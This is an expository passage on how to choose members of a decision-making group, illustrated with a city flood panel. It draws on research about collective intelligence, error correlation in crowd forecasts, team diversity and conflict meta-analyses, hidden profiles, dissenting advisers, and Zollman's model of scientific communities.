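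Barlow and Dennis found no general factor, and only half of the six correlations among their four tasks were positive. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta did find a general factor in three studies with 106 groups, but concluded that it came from the intelligence of the groups' members. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups in those three studies.

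The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta's groups solved problems that resemble those on individual IQ tests, while Woolley's also brainstormed and typed. In a 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues of 85 students in 29 groups, members' mean IQ had a correlation of 0.69 with the group's performance on pattern puzzles, but only 0.24 with its total score on five varied tasks. A panel can probably rely on IQ scores when choosing members if its work resembles an IQ test, but it has less reason to if its work is more varied.

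In the same study, a model with two factors fitted the results better than one with c alone. Neither the eyes test nor equal speaking turns nor the proportion of women significantly predicted group performance, but with only 29 groups, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The correlation with the eyes test was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.6. The two-factor model also fitted poorly by the usual standards, so the study gives more reason to doubt c than to accept any particular replacement.

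Rowe and colleagues also criticise Riedl and colleagues for combining 22 studies that all came from the same research programme and leaving out other published tests. If something about the programme's tasks or methods favours a general factor, adding more of its studies will not remove the problem, so the large total number of groups is less reassuring than it looks. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a later analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies, found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, so supporters of c have themselves moved towards a more complicated account.

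### What a recruiter can use

Even if c is real, it is a score for a whole group. Most of this research measured groups without moving their members into new ones, so it cannot show whether somebody from a group with high c will improve the next group she joins. Carnegie Mellon University (2021), summarizing research by Riedl and colleagues, says the measure can help people assemble groups with high collective intelligence. The most direct way would be to try several complete panels and keep the best one together, much as Muir selected whole families of hens.

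The likely gain is modest. In the review by Rowe and colleagues, c correlated on average 0.26 with performance on a separate task, and nearly all the evidence came from Woolley and her collaborators. With that correlation, if the flood panel tried each of its four applicants in turn and kept the version with the highest c, its expected performance would improve by about 0.27 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the four versions differ as much as unrelated groups do, but they probably differ less because most of their members are the same.

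Members' mean IQ may predict group performance about as well as c does, and it is much easier to measure. Earlier reviews put its correlation with group performance at 0.28, but Rowe and colleagues found only 0.06 in the five samples where researchers had measured both IQ and performance on a separate task. Rowe and colleagues advise organisations to keep using individual intelligence tests until there is better evidence for c.

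Randomly rotating people through groups gives a better basis for choosing them by what they add, because it measures each person's effect on several groups. That effect is probably real but small, so it should change the order of applicants who are close in ability but seldom put a weak one first. To choose the engineer, the city could run ten rounds of weekly forecasts, rotating all four applicants at random through small groups of sitting members. It should score each group's forecast against the actual river level and also record each person's private forecast, to distinguish applicants who forecast well themselves from those who help others forecast well.

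## When a difference in approach is worth a loss of ability

Suppose two hydrologists on the flood panel forecast river levels and the city averages their numbers. Each hydrologist's errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of 8.9 centimetres. Adding a third hydrologist just like them would reduce it to 8.6. The archivist is a worse forecaster, with a standard deviation of 14, but suppose her errors are uncorrelated with theirs. Adding her instead would reduce it to 7.6, which is more than three times the reduction from adding the third hydrologist.

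### Adding a less accurate judge

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, offer a general way to work this out. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has an expected squared error no greater than that of one member picked at random, where the pick may favour members with better records. If the judges are unbiased and the quantity they estimate is fixed, this means:

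error variance of the weighted average ≤ expected error variance of the member picked

The full condition adds the squares of any biases and allows for a quantity that itself varies.

The condition compares a crowd with one of its own members, but its left-hand side is the crowd's expected error. The city can therefore calculate that side once for each candidate and choose the candidate who makes it smallest. Suppose the panel takes a simple average, and its n sitting members each have an error standard deviation of s and an error correlation of r with one another. A candidate has a standard deviation of t and a correlation of c with each of them. The sitting members contribute the same amount whoever joins, so the best candidate is the one with the lowest value of:

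t² + 2ncst

Her own error variance counts once, but the covariance between her errors and a colleague's counts 2n times. A candidate does exactly as well as another judge like the sitting members when:

t² + 2ncst = s²(1 + 2nr)

For the two hydrologists, the right-hand side is 340. The table gives the largest standard deviation a third judge can have before the city would do better adding another similar hydrologist, or adding nobody.

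| Correlation with the two hydrologists | Break-even against a similar hydrologist | Break-even against an empty seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 cm | 20.0 cm |
| 0.3 | 13.4 cm | 14.9 cm |
| 0.6 | 10.0 cm | 11.3 cm |
| 0.8 | 8.4 cm | 9.6 cm |

A judge whose errors are unrelated to her colleagues' can be almost twice as inaccurate as they are and still be the better choice. If her errors have a correlation of 0.3 with theirs, she can be only about a third less accurate. At 0.8, she has to be more accurate than they are to be worth adding to the group.

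Larger panels can accept weaker members if those members are different enough. A candidate whose errors are unrelated to the hydrologists' is as useful to a panel of two as a third hydrologist if the candidate's error is no more than 18.4 centimetres. For a panel of four considering a fifth member, that limit rises to 24.1 centimetres. If the candidate's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the hydrologists', the limit rises only from 13.4 to 14.9 centimetres.

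Experiments on styles of thinking show the same pattern. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three studies that combined intuitive and analytical judgements. The mixed crowds did better than purely analytical or purely intuitive crowds, and their advantage grew with crowd size before levelling off. In two of the studies, the errors of an intuitive and an analytical judge were less correlated, on average, than those of two judges who used the same process. In the third, the analytical judges were individually more accurate, but mixed crowds still beat purely analytical ones.

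Bias can strengthen the case for a judge with a different approach. If the two hydrologists share a model that predicts levels 6 centimetres too low on average, adding a candidate whose forecasts run 6 centimetres too high cuts the bias of the group's average forecast from 6 centimetres to 2, and the squared bias from 36 to 4.

Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the others. This advice needs care because they define the wisest crowd as the one whose accuracy most exceeds that of its individual members, and a panel can widen that gap by adding a very inaccurate member. Suppose the city replaces the archivist with someone whose errors are also unrelated to the hydrologists' but have a standard deviation of 25. The members' average error variance rises from 132 to 275, and the panel's error variance rises from 57 to 105. The gap more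 than doubles, but the panel now forecasts worse than the two hydrologists did alone.

### How well the city must know its candidates

A small change in a correlation can decide the choice between ability and difference. Suppose the panel has four hydrologists like the two above. The best hydrologist applying has a standard deviation of 8 and a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The archivist still has a standard deviation of 14. If her correlation with them is 0.2, adding her brings the panel's error to 7.8 centimetres, compared with 7.9 for the hydrologist. If it is 0.3, adding her brings the error only to 8.1, and the city should choose the hydrologist.

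Thirty past forecasts are too few to distinguish these cases. With 30 forecasts, an estimated correlation of 0.2 between two people's errors has a standard error of about 0.18. The city would need about 370 forecasts to reduce that to 0.05.

The same problem affects attempts to give each judge the ideal weight. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, explain that the theoretically best weights favour accurate judges whose judgements correlate weakly with everyone else's. But weights estimated from a few past judgements are unstable. For two unbiased judges with standard deviations of 10 and 14, the best weight on the less accurate judge is 12.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the correlation is 0.8, her best weight is about −17%, so the panel should move its forecast away from hers. An analyst with only a short record of their judgements could easily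 mistake one correlation for the other.

Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for deciding when a group should switch from a simple average to a weighted one. The group keeps the simple average unless its records are long enough to make an improvement likely. In their simulations, the test made fewer mistakes on small samples than cross-validation, the usual method of checking a rule on data held back from the analysis.

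A recruiter with a short record can still ask why a candidate's errors would differ from the group's. The archivist works from parish registers and the hydrologists work from gauges, so a faulty gauge can't affect her forecasts. This difference in sources is a better reason to expect a low correlation between her errors and theirs than six forecasts in which she happened to disagree with them.

### Why a panel should not seek disagreement for its own sake

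Under the diversity prediction theorem, a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. A new member changes both terms, so adding variance doesn't always reduce the group's error. Suppose two members forecast that a river will crest at 105 and 115, and it crests at 100. Their average forecast has a squared error of 100. A third forecast of 85 raises the variance from 25 to 156 and reduces the squared error to about 3. A third forecast of 160 instead raises the variance to 572 but increases the squared error to 711. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* notes that the theorem doesn't restrict how the two terms move together, except that the variance can't exceed the average squared error.

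Crowds of economists tended to forecast less accurately when their members disagreed more. *Wisdom of crowds* compared the spread of forecasts with the crowd's error in about 200 rounds of forecasts of American output for each of three horizons. The correlation was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for a year ahead. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, later cited this work as having found no meaningful correlation. That is an odd summary of the figures, but neither reading supports increasing the spread of forecasts.

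The positive correlation doesn't show that varied panels forecast badly either, because economists both disagree more and make larger errors in quarters that are harder to predict. *Wisdom of crowds* found a similar correlation, 0.39 for the current quarter, among simulated forecasters who were unbiased and independent.

A fairer test keeps the question the same and varies the group. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students to guess the number of sweets in a jar, then drew 10,000 random subgroups of each of several sizes from their answers. Correlations between a subgroup's spread and its error ranged from −0.005 to 0.07 for the sweets, and from −0.11 to 0.28, with no consistent direction, for guesses about the length of a paper strip. But nobody had chosen the subgroups' members for having different methods,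 so the experiment is stronger evidence against valuing spread than against valuing a new source of evidence.

The economists' records suggest that a new source could be very valuable. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analysed 15,455 forecasting contests with an average of 35 participants. The average error was about 22% for a randomly chosen economist and about 20% for the crowd. If the economists had been unbiased and independent, averaging 35 of them should have removed most of the error. In *Wisdom of crowds*, the simulated independent forecasters disagreed as much as the real ones, but as a crowd they were about ten times as accurate. The real crowd's members must therefore have shared most of its error. Another economist with the same data and an eccentric number would increase the disagreement but do little to reduce the shared error.

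### Contribution scores

A group with a good record of past forecasts can measure a member's value without estimating every correlation. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, score each judge by how much worse the crowd's forecasts become without that judge. They keep the judges with positive scores and give more weight to those who contribute more. In a study of 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events, this method did better than either a simple average or weighting judges by their own accuracy.

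Suppose the river crests at 100 centimetres, two hydrologists forecast 112 and 110, and the archivist forecasts 84. Her error is the largest, but the average of the three forecasts is 102, only 2 centimetres too high. The table shows what happens when the city removes each of them in turn.

| Member removed | Her own error | Error of the remaining two | Contribution (fall in squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
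| Hydrologist who said 112 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Hydrologist who said 110 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Archivist who said 84 | 16 | 11 | 117 |

One flood is not enough to judge her, since she might have erred in the same direction as the hydrologists. If she had said 116, she would have made the average estimate worse and scored about −39. But if she is equally likely to be 16 too low or 16 too high when the hydrologists are too high, her contribution still averages about 39. A contribution score reflects both her inaccuracy and the independence of her errors.

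A member's score also depends on who else is in the group. If two archivists on the panel had read the same registers and made the same forecasts, each could get a low score because the panel would still have the other, even though losing both would harm it badly. A city that used the scores to dismiss members should therefore dismiss one at a time and recalculate the scores after each dismissal.

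For the same reason, the city can't give an applicant a contribution score until it has compared her forecasts with the panel's. It could ask all four applicants to forecast privately for a season while the panel continues as usual, and then calculate how much each would have improved the panel's average. This is worth trying when there are enough questions, because Olsson and Loveday found that economists chosen by their effect on the crowd did better than those chosen by their own accuracy.

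### Demographic variety as a proxy

Age, sex and nationality are much easier to observe than error correlation, so a recruiter might hope that a demographically varied panel would also make varied errors. In simulations and survey studies, de Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, identified three conditions that all have to hold before such a panel can be more accurate:

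- People's social group must predict their judgements.
- The difference between groups must be at least moderate in size.
- The groups' average estimates must lie on either side of the truth.

Their seven survey studies suggest that real judgement tasks rarely meet these conditions. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018), participants completed nine tasks, including predicting the points in a football game and votes for presidential candidates. The researchers then averaged the answers of eight people at a time. Diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate than homogeneous ones, but usually only slightly.

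Some arithmetic shows why the margin is small. Suppose individual estimates within each social group vary with a standard deviation of 10, and one group's average is 1 too high while the other's is 1 too low. The average of eight people's estimates has a typical error of 3.7 if all eight come from one group, and 3.5 if four come from each. Although the groups' biases cancel, mixing the groups reduces the error by only 4%, because people differ much more within the groups than between them. If the groups' averages were 5 too high and 5 too low, mixing them would reduce the typical error from 6.1 to 3.5.

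The benefit of mixing also depends on whether the groups err in the same direction. If one group's average is 2 too high and the other's is 12 too high, the mixed crowd is 7 too high on average, so the city would do better with eight people from the more accurate group.

De Oliveira and Nisbett studied crowds whose members made estimates separately, but demographic variety might also affect how people respond to one another. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment in which Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people in South East Asia and North America to ethnically homogeneous or diverse artificial markets. The traders all had the information they needed to value the properties, and they communicated only by buying and selling. In both places, traders in diverse markets were more likely to price properties accurately and less prone to bubbles.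 This may be because people copy others less readily when they don't expect those others to think as they do. If so, a mixed panel could do better in discussion even if its members' private estimates were no more varied.

### Teams that work together

Most working teams have to divide the work and settle disagreements, and differences between members can make both harder. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest review of how diversity relates to team performance. The researchers registered their questions and methods in advance, searched in 13 languages, and combined 2,638 effects from 615 reports.

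| Kind of diversity | Number of effects | Average correlation with performance | Range containing 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |
| All | 2,638 | 0.024 | −0.167 to 0.215 |

All four average correlations are statistically significant but well below 0.1, which the researchers had chosen as the smallest correlation worth caring about. If diversity and performance are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.024 means that the more diverse of two random teams will do better about 50.8% of the time. The team with the higher mean IQ will do better 59% of the time.

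These results bear only loosely on the archivist's case for a seat. Nearly a third of the effects in the "cognitive" category concerned differences in level of education, and another 28% concerned differences in people's degrees. A hydrologist with a doctorate and one with a bachelor's degree may use the same river model. Job-related diversity, mostly differences in members' functions and length of service, is at least as close to a difference in knowledge, and it had the highest average. But that average fell from 0.042 to 0.025 when the researchers used only objective measures of performance, so some of the apparent advantage may come from how people rate varied teams.

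Diversity was more useful where a theorist would expect it to be. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, against 0.020 for other teams, and 0.056 for creative and innovative results, against 0.020 for other results. Even the higher averages are small. More complex tasks also went with higher correlations for cognitive and job-related diversity, but not for demographic diversity, and this link was weaker once the researchers accounted for other features of the studies.

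Earlier meta-analyses found similarly small overall effects, and some help explain why. Wallrich and colleagues report that a 2021 analysis by Triana and colleagues found no link between performance and differences in personality, values and culture, although such differences were associated with more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worse teamwork (−0.13). A 2006 analysis by Peeters and colleagues found that teams whose members varied more in conscientiousness performed worse (a correlation of −0.24). A panel may benefit from disagreement about river models and still suffer if only half its members prepare for meetings.

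Nearly all of this evidence is observational. Successful firms may attract a wider range of people, so performance could affect diversity as well as the reverse. The correlations also don't compare a candidate who brings a different approach with a more able one, so a city can't use them to decide how much ability to give up for a new method.

One field experiment came closer to that question by varying the mix of cognitive ability in student teams that started real companies (Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2017, as reported by Wallrich and colleagues). Teams with a wider mix did better than those with a narrower mix, whatever their average ability. But this was a difference in members' ability, not in how they approached problems. When two teams have the same average, the more mixed one usually has a stronger best member, so the result could also mean that a start-up depends heavily on its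 most able founder.

### A null result in group foraging

*Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (Higashi, 2026) examines whether the combination of members matters once their individual performance is known. It re-analyses three experiments with 621, 128 and 1,133 participants. In one, people tracked a moving resource through a three-dimensional virtual space. In another, they searched for rewards in the video game Minecraft, and in the third, they looked for a hidden scoring region on a screen.

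Predictions based on members' individual behavior had a correlation of 0.55 with group performance in all three experiments. In two of them, the prediction was the average of the members' individual performance. Higashi found no credible evidence that how the members were combined made a further difference, and any such effect was probably small, given his equivalence bound of 0.06.

This is good evidence for choosing able individuals when everybody does the same job with the same tools. It is much weaker evidence about the archivist, because no forager had a method or body of knowledge that the others lacked, and nobody tried to assemble unusual combinations when the groups formed.

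Another of Higashi's results counts against relying only on individual tests. People differed consistently in whether they followed companions who were succeeding, but how they behaved when alone did not predict this at all. A city that needs a member who can tell which colleague to listen to will have to watch applicants work in a group.

### One missing skill

A small average correlation is compatible with a few very large gains. Suppose half of all teams have a member with an unusual background. In 5% of those teams, that member supplies something essential and raises performance by one standard deviation, and in the other 95% the unusual background makes no difference. The correlation between having such a member and performance would be about 0.025, almost exactly the overall average that Wallrich and colleagues found. A manager who read only the average would conclude that unusual backgrounds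 hardly matter, and would overlook the large gain in one in twenty of the teams that have such a member.

The real results vary enough for something like this to be happening. If the true correlations are normally distributed, the 80% range in the table implies that about 30% of them exceed 0.1 and about 20% fall below −0.1. But differences in tasks, countries and measurements could also produce this variation, so it doesn't prove that missing skills are the cause.

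The usual measures of diversity make such gains hard to find. More than a third of the effects were measured with the Blau index, which is the probability that two members drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. A panel of four hydrologists and an accountant scores 0.32, the same as a panel of four hydrologists and a structural engineer. But if the panel is designing a flood barrier and none of the hydrologists can calculate the load on a wall, the engineer is worth far more than the accountant.

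Suppose the barrier will work only if the panel gets five things right: the hydrology, the structure, the soil, the law and the budget. The panel has a 90% chance of getting each one right except the structure, where it has a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, the design has a 13% chance of success. The city could add a brilliant hydrologist, who would raise the chance of getting the hydrology right to 99%, or a mediocre structural engineer, who would raise the chance for the structure to 60%.

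| Panel | Chance that the whole design works |
|---|---|
| As it is | 13% |
| With the brilliant hydrologist | 14% |
| With the mediocre structural engineer | 39% |

The engineer is valuable here because a single failure ruins the design and nobody else can prevent a structural one. If the panel already had a 90% chance of getting the structure right, the design would have a 59% chance of success without her. If she independently caught 60% of the remaining structural mistakes, that chance would rise only to 63%. Averaged over many panels, most of which already had a good structural engineer, adding another would seem to help little.

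Before it advertises the seat, the city can look for such gaps by reviewing the panel's past failures. It can ask which of them a person with a particular skill would have prevented, then check whether any sitting member has that skill. If the missing skill is structural calculation, the advertisement should ask for it, and the city should choose a competent engineer over a better hydrologist. If the panel's worst forecasts were all too low because every member trusted the same gauge, the city should look for somebody with other evidence, and the archivist's registers are worth some loss of accuracy. An applicant's unusual background is a weak reason to pass over a more able applicant unless it fills a gap of this kind or the city has another good reason to expect her errors to differ from the panel's.

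## When agreement helps a group and when it hides errors

If a city only averages the forecasts of its flood panel's members, an archivist on the panel can improve the result without telling the others what she has read in her registers. But if the panel has to choose one flood defence, she must tell them. Groups often fail to discuss what only one member knows, especially when everyone agrees at the start.

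Suppose three members must choose between a wall and an overflow basin, and eleven equally important facts bear on the choice. Four facts favour the wall, and all three members know them. Seven favour the basin, but only one of these is known to all three. Each member also knows two that the others don't.

| | Facts for the wall | Facts for the basin |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the hydrologist | 4 | 3 |
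| Known to the archivist | 4 | 3 |
| Known to the engineer | 4 | 3 |
| Known to the panel as a whole | 4 | 7 |

Each member knows four facts that favor the wall and three that favor the basin, so the panel would choose the wall unanimously. The members all make the same mistake even though they know different things. If just one of them mentioned the two facts that only she knows, the other two would count five facts for the basin and four for the wall. This kind of problem is called a hidden profile, and the panel has to share such facts to solve it.

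### Facts that only one member knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) uses this pattern of facts to explain why discussion often fails. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. If each member mentions 30% of the facts she knows in favour of the wall but only 15% of those in favour of the basin, the panel will hear, on average, 2.6 of the four facts for the wall and 1.3 of the seven for the basin.

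Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and each of his rivals had four. When every member read all the facts, 83% of groups chose him. In the other groups, each member read only two of his good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of each group still had every fact between them, and the researchers had warned them that other members might know things they didn't, but only 18% of these groups chose him.

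In one version of the experiment, discussion raised support for an inferior candidate from 61% of members to 75%. Only seven of the groups whose members had incomplete descriptions of the candidates chose the best one, and each of those seven had at least two members who already favoured him.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when they faced a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew.

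Shared goals alone don't solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which researchers gave all members of each group the same preferences and paid them for choosing well, but most groups still chose an inferior option.

Familiarity may help more. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked three-person groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case, in a study reported in *Group composition and decision making*. When everyone had the same evidence, groups of strangers did best. When members held different clues, the best groups were those in which all three knew one another, or two did and the third was a stranger. This supports part of the agreement view, since people may find it easier to offer an odd fact to colleagues they know.

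### Groups that start out disagreeing

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more facts if their members disagreed at the start. They gave some groups descriptions that split support between the two inferior candidates, but only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of groups whose descriptions all favoured the same inferior candidate. The difference was not statistically significant. The test was also weak, because only six of the experiment's 56 groups were unanimous before discussion, so most of the groups that were meant to agree also had some disagreement.

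In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. One candidate was the best and the other three were equally attractive, so all three members could prefer different candidates and all be wrong. Groups that started out unanimous for a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out disagreeing did significantly better even when no member had the right answer at the start, and better still when one did. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense, and to some extent by making it less one-sided.

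It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed. In an earlier study by Brodbeck and colleagues, the success rate was 0% for unanimous groups, 5% for groups with one dissenter and 50% for groups in which everyone disagreed. But that study had only three options, so when all three members disagreed, one of them had to favor the correct one. The 50% success rate may therefore be due more to that member's presence than to the disagreement.

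These experiments strengthen the case against a group choosing members for sharing its conclusions. If the archivist already agrees with the others about the levee, the panel may settle the question before she mentions her registers. She is more likely to bring them up if they have led her to a different answer.

But the researchers designed these problems so that the obvious answer was wrong, and nobody knows how often real committees face such problems. If hidden profiles make up only one decision in twenty, even a perfect method for solving them would improve at most 5% of decisions. On the rest, early agreement may simply save time.

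### Appointed critics

A unanimous panel could ask one member to play devil's advocate, arguing against the favoured option whatever she thinks of it. Many experiments have found that such techniques improve decisions. But *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) points out that in most of these experiments every member had the same information. So the techniques may have helped people think through what they already knew without making them better at sharing facts.

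Greitemeyer and colleagues gave groups of three a series of four hidden profiles. In some groups, members took turns arguing for each of the three options. These groups discussed more facts than groups that talked freely. With practice, they also brought up more of the facts that only one member knew, but their decisions did not significantly improve.

One reason may be that people judge a new fact in light of what they already prefer. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if their members exchanged every relevant fact.

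Real dissenters seem to be more useful than devil's advocates. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared them with several kinds of devil's advocate, and found that people who faced a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Perhaps people more easily dismiss a critic who may not believe what she is saying. A panel should therefore try to include a member who actually doubts the levee, and appoint a devil's advocate only if it has none.

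Several simpler remedies have also failed. Greitemeyer and colleagues report that groups continued to favour shared facts when researchers told them to collect all the information before stating a preference, held them accountable for their decision, or warned them that members had different information. Telling members who was likely to know what did help. Greitemeyer and colleagues doubt this is practical, because people seldom know beforehand which facts their colleagues lack. But a city that chose the archivist because of her registers does know this, so the chair can ask her what they contain.

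### What disagreement costs

Disagreement can also make a team work worse. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, the latest meta-analysis of conflict in teams, distinguish four kinds of conflict:

| Conflict about | Number of samples | Average correlation with performance | Range containing 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, including its goals | 211 | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
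| Personal relationships | 204 | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| Process, or how to carry out the work | 40 | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Status within the team | 15 | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

If conflict and performance are normally distributed, the team with more conflict about the task will do better in about 47% of random pairs of teams, compared with 38% for the team with more conflict about status.

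Earlier meta-analyses disagreed about the average correlation between task conflict and team performance, which was −0.23 in one from 2003 and −0.01 in one from 2012. The new figure rests on more evidence, but it doesn't prove that arguing about the task harms teams, because failing teams also have more to argue about. Yuan and colleagues found that the correlations were more negative when members rated their own team's performance and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time.

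The correlation between task conflict and performance also varies with the type of work. It was an estimated −0.34 for production and service teams, but only about −0.05 for decision-making teams. In the eight samples that measured decision quality, the average correlation was 0.19, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.67, so this is weak evidence that task conflict improves decisions.

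Task conflict harms performance most when it occurs with personal conflict. In the researchers' model, the correlation between task conflict and performance was 0.07, not significantly different from zero, in samples where task and personal conflict were unrelated. It was −0.25 in samples where the two had a correlation of 0.8. Yuan and colleagues advise managers to step in before members take disagreements about the work personally.

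The wording of the questions may also explain some of the bad results. Studies that asked teams about their "conflicts" and disagreements found an average correlation of −0.12, while those that used a scale about debates and discussions found an average of about 0.17. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other features of the studies. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead examined what members preferred before they met. A team that starts out divided but settles the matter calmly may report little conflict, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' results are compatible with the meta-analysis.

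The flood panel could therefore welcome disagreement about the levee while trying to prevent disputes about who is in charge. It can settle in advance who chairs the meetings, who decides and how long a discussion may last.

### An adviser who disagrees

Even people who want the same outcome may hide evidence from one another when they disagree. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik examined this in their 2009 paper *Opinions as Incentives*. In their model, an adviser and a decision-maker have the same goal but different initial beliefs. The adviser can work to obtain evidence and then show it or withhold it, but he can't forge it.

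Suppose the panel's chair expects the river to crest at 100 centimetres, and an adviser expects 120. Each gives their own estimate a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The adviser can run a survey, and each of them would then move their estimate halfway to the survey's result. The chair sets the official forecast, and both want it to be as accurate as possible.

An adviser who agreed with the chair would expect the survey to reduce the squared error of her forecast from 400 to 200. The adviser who disagrees thinks her forecast is too low, so he expects the survey to reduce the squared error from 800 to 300. He expects a reduction of 500 rather than 200, which gives him two and a half times as much reason to do the work.

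But suppose the survey result is 80. If he shows it to the chair, she will lower her forecast to 90. His own estimate has fallen to 100, which is already the official forecast, so he keeps quiet. If she takes his silence to mean that he has nothing to report, he will hide any result between 60 and 100.

Given the chair's beliefs, about 42% of results fall in that range. But many of them would have changed her forecast only a little, so the results he does show her still provide 79% of the survey's full value. If he completes the survey at least 27% more often than an adviser who agrees with her, he is therefore more useful to her.

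A chair who understands the adviser's motives will treat his silence as a sign of a low result and reduce her forecast. This gives him another reason to run the survey and show her what he finds. Because of these incentives, Che and Kartik favour an adviser who disagrees somewhat with the chair.

This advice applies only when advisers need a motive to gather evidence and the chair makes the decision herself. If the evidence would arrive anyway, as gauge readings do, disagreeing with the chair only gives an adviser more reason to hide it. And an adviser who can set the forecast no longer needs evidence to persuade her. Van den Steen's managers delegate to people who share their beliefs, but a chair who wants the benefits of disagreement should ask a dissenter only for evidence.

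### Giving up the better treatment too early

Communities of researchers can also agree too soon. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be correct for most ulcers. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce a model of how a community can drop a good idea.

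In his model, scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one, which is in fact slightly better. Each uses whichever treatment she thinks is better and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Only scientists who use the new treatment produce evidence about it, so if a run of bad luck persuades everyone to stop using it, nobody will discover the mistake.

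Zollman found that when all the scientists in a community saw each other's results, they agreed faster than when each heard from only a few neighbours, but they were more likely to agree on the worse treatment.

An example with three doctors shows why. The old treatment cures 50% of patients. The new one cures 60%, but the doctors know only that it cures either 60% or 40%. Each success therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. All three doctors start with odds of 1.2 to 1, treat one patient a month, and give up the new treatment once its failures outnumber its successes.

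If the three doctors work alone, each has a two-thirds chance of eventually giving up on the new treatment, even though it is better. The chance that all three give up is only 30%, so in the other 70% of cases at least one keeps using it and can later persuade the others. If they pool their results every month, they all give up together 54% of the time, so the better treatment survives in only 46% of cases.

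But patients are worse off until the doctors compare results. Each doctor working alone has only a one-third chance of staying with the better treatment, compared with 46% if they share results.

A stubborn colleague can have much the same effect as isolation. Suppose the doctors share everything, but one of them starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the new treatment. She won't give up on it until failures outnumber successes by six. If the new treatment is better, it now stays in use at least 91% of the time, and the others can return to it as her results improve. If it is worse, the doctors will give it to about 30 patients before she gives up, and about three fewer of them will recover than would have under the old treatment.

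Zollman also found that strong initial beliefs could preserve a useful variety of approaches. But when scientists both held extreme beliefs and heard little from one another, they could disagree indefinitely. He concluded that a community needs variety only until it has gathered enough evidence.

In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested how much the benefit of limited communication depended on the model's settings. They found the benefit only in a narrow range, where few scientists, small samples and little difference between the treatments made the problem hard to learn about. In the example, if each doctor treated 100 patients a month instead of one, the doctors would keep the better treatment more than 99.9% of the time even while sharing everything, so limiting communication could hardly improve their results.

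Zollman's result is therefore a poor reason for researchers with plenty of data to keep their findings from one another. It could still apply to people who study rare floods, because they have much less data.

### Uniform teams in a varied field

A field can combine agreement and variety by having many different teams, each of them uniform. A reader proposed this in the comments on Pace's dialogue about hiring, *Field-Building and Deep Models*. A uniform team could explore one approach deeply, even one that looks bad at first. Large differences among teams would let the field explore widely, which matters most if a few approaches are far better than the rest. The reader compared this to evolution, which has produced wings, fins and legs but doesn't mix them at random within a single litter.

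Zollman's model gives the proposal some support. A team that trusts its own approach will keep testing it after others have given up, as the stubborn doctor does. Mixing people within every team could even reduce the variety of approaches across the field. If each team has the same mix of views and follows its majority, all the teams will choose the same approach.

But the proposal can create hidden profiles between teams. If the hydrologist, the archivist and the engineer in the first example were each a separate team, everyone within a team would know the same facts. Discussion within a team couldn't correct the mistake, and all three teams would recommend the wall. The field still needs people who move between teams, or meetings where each team reports facts that the others lack.

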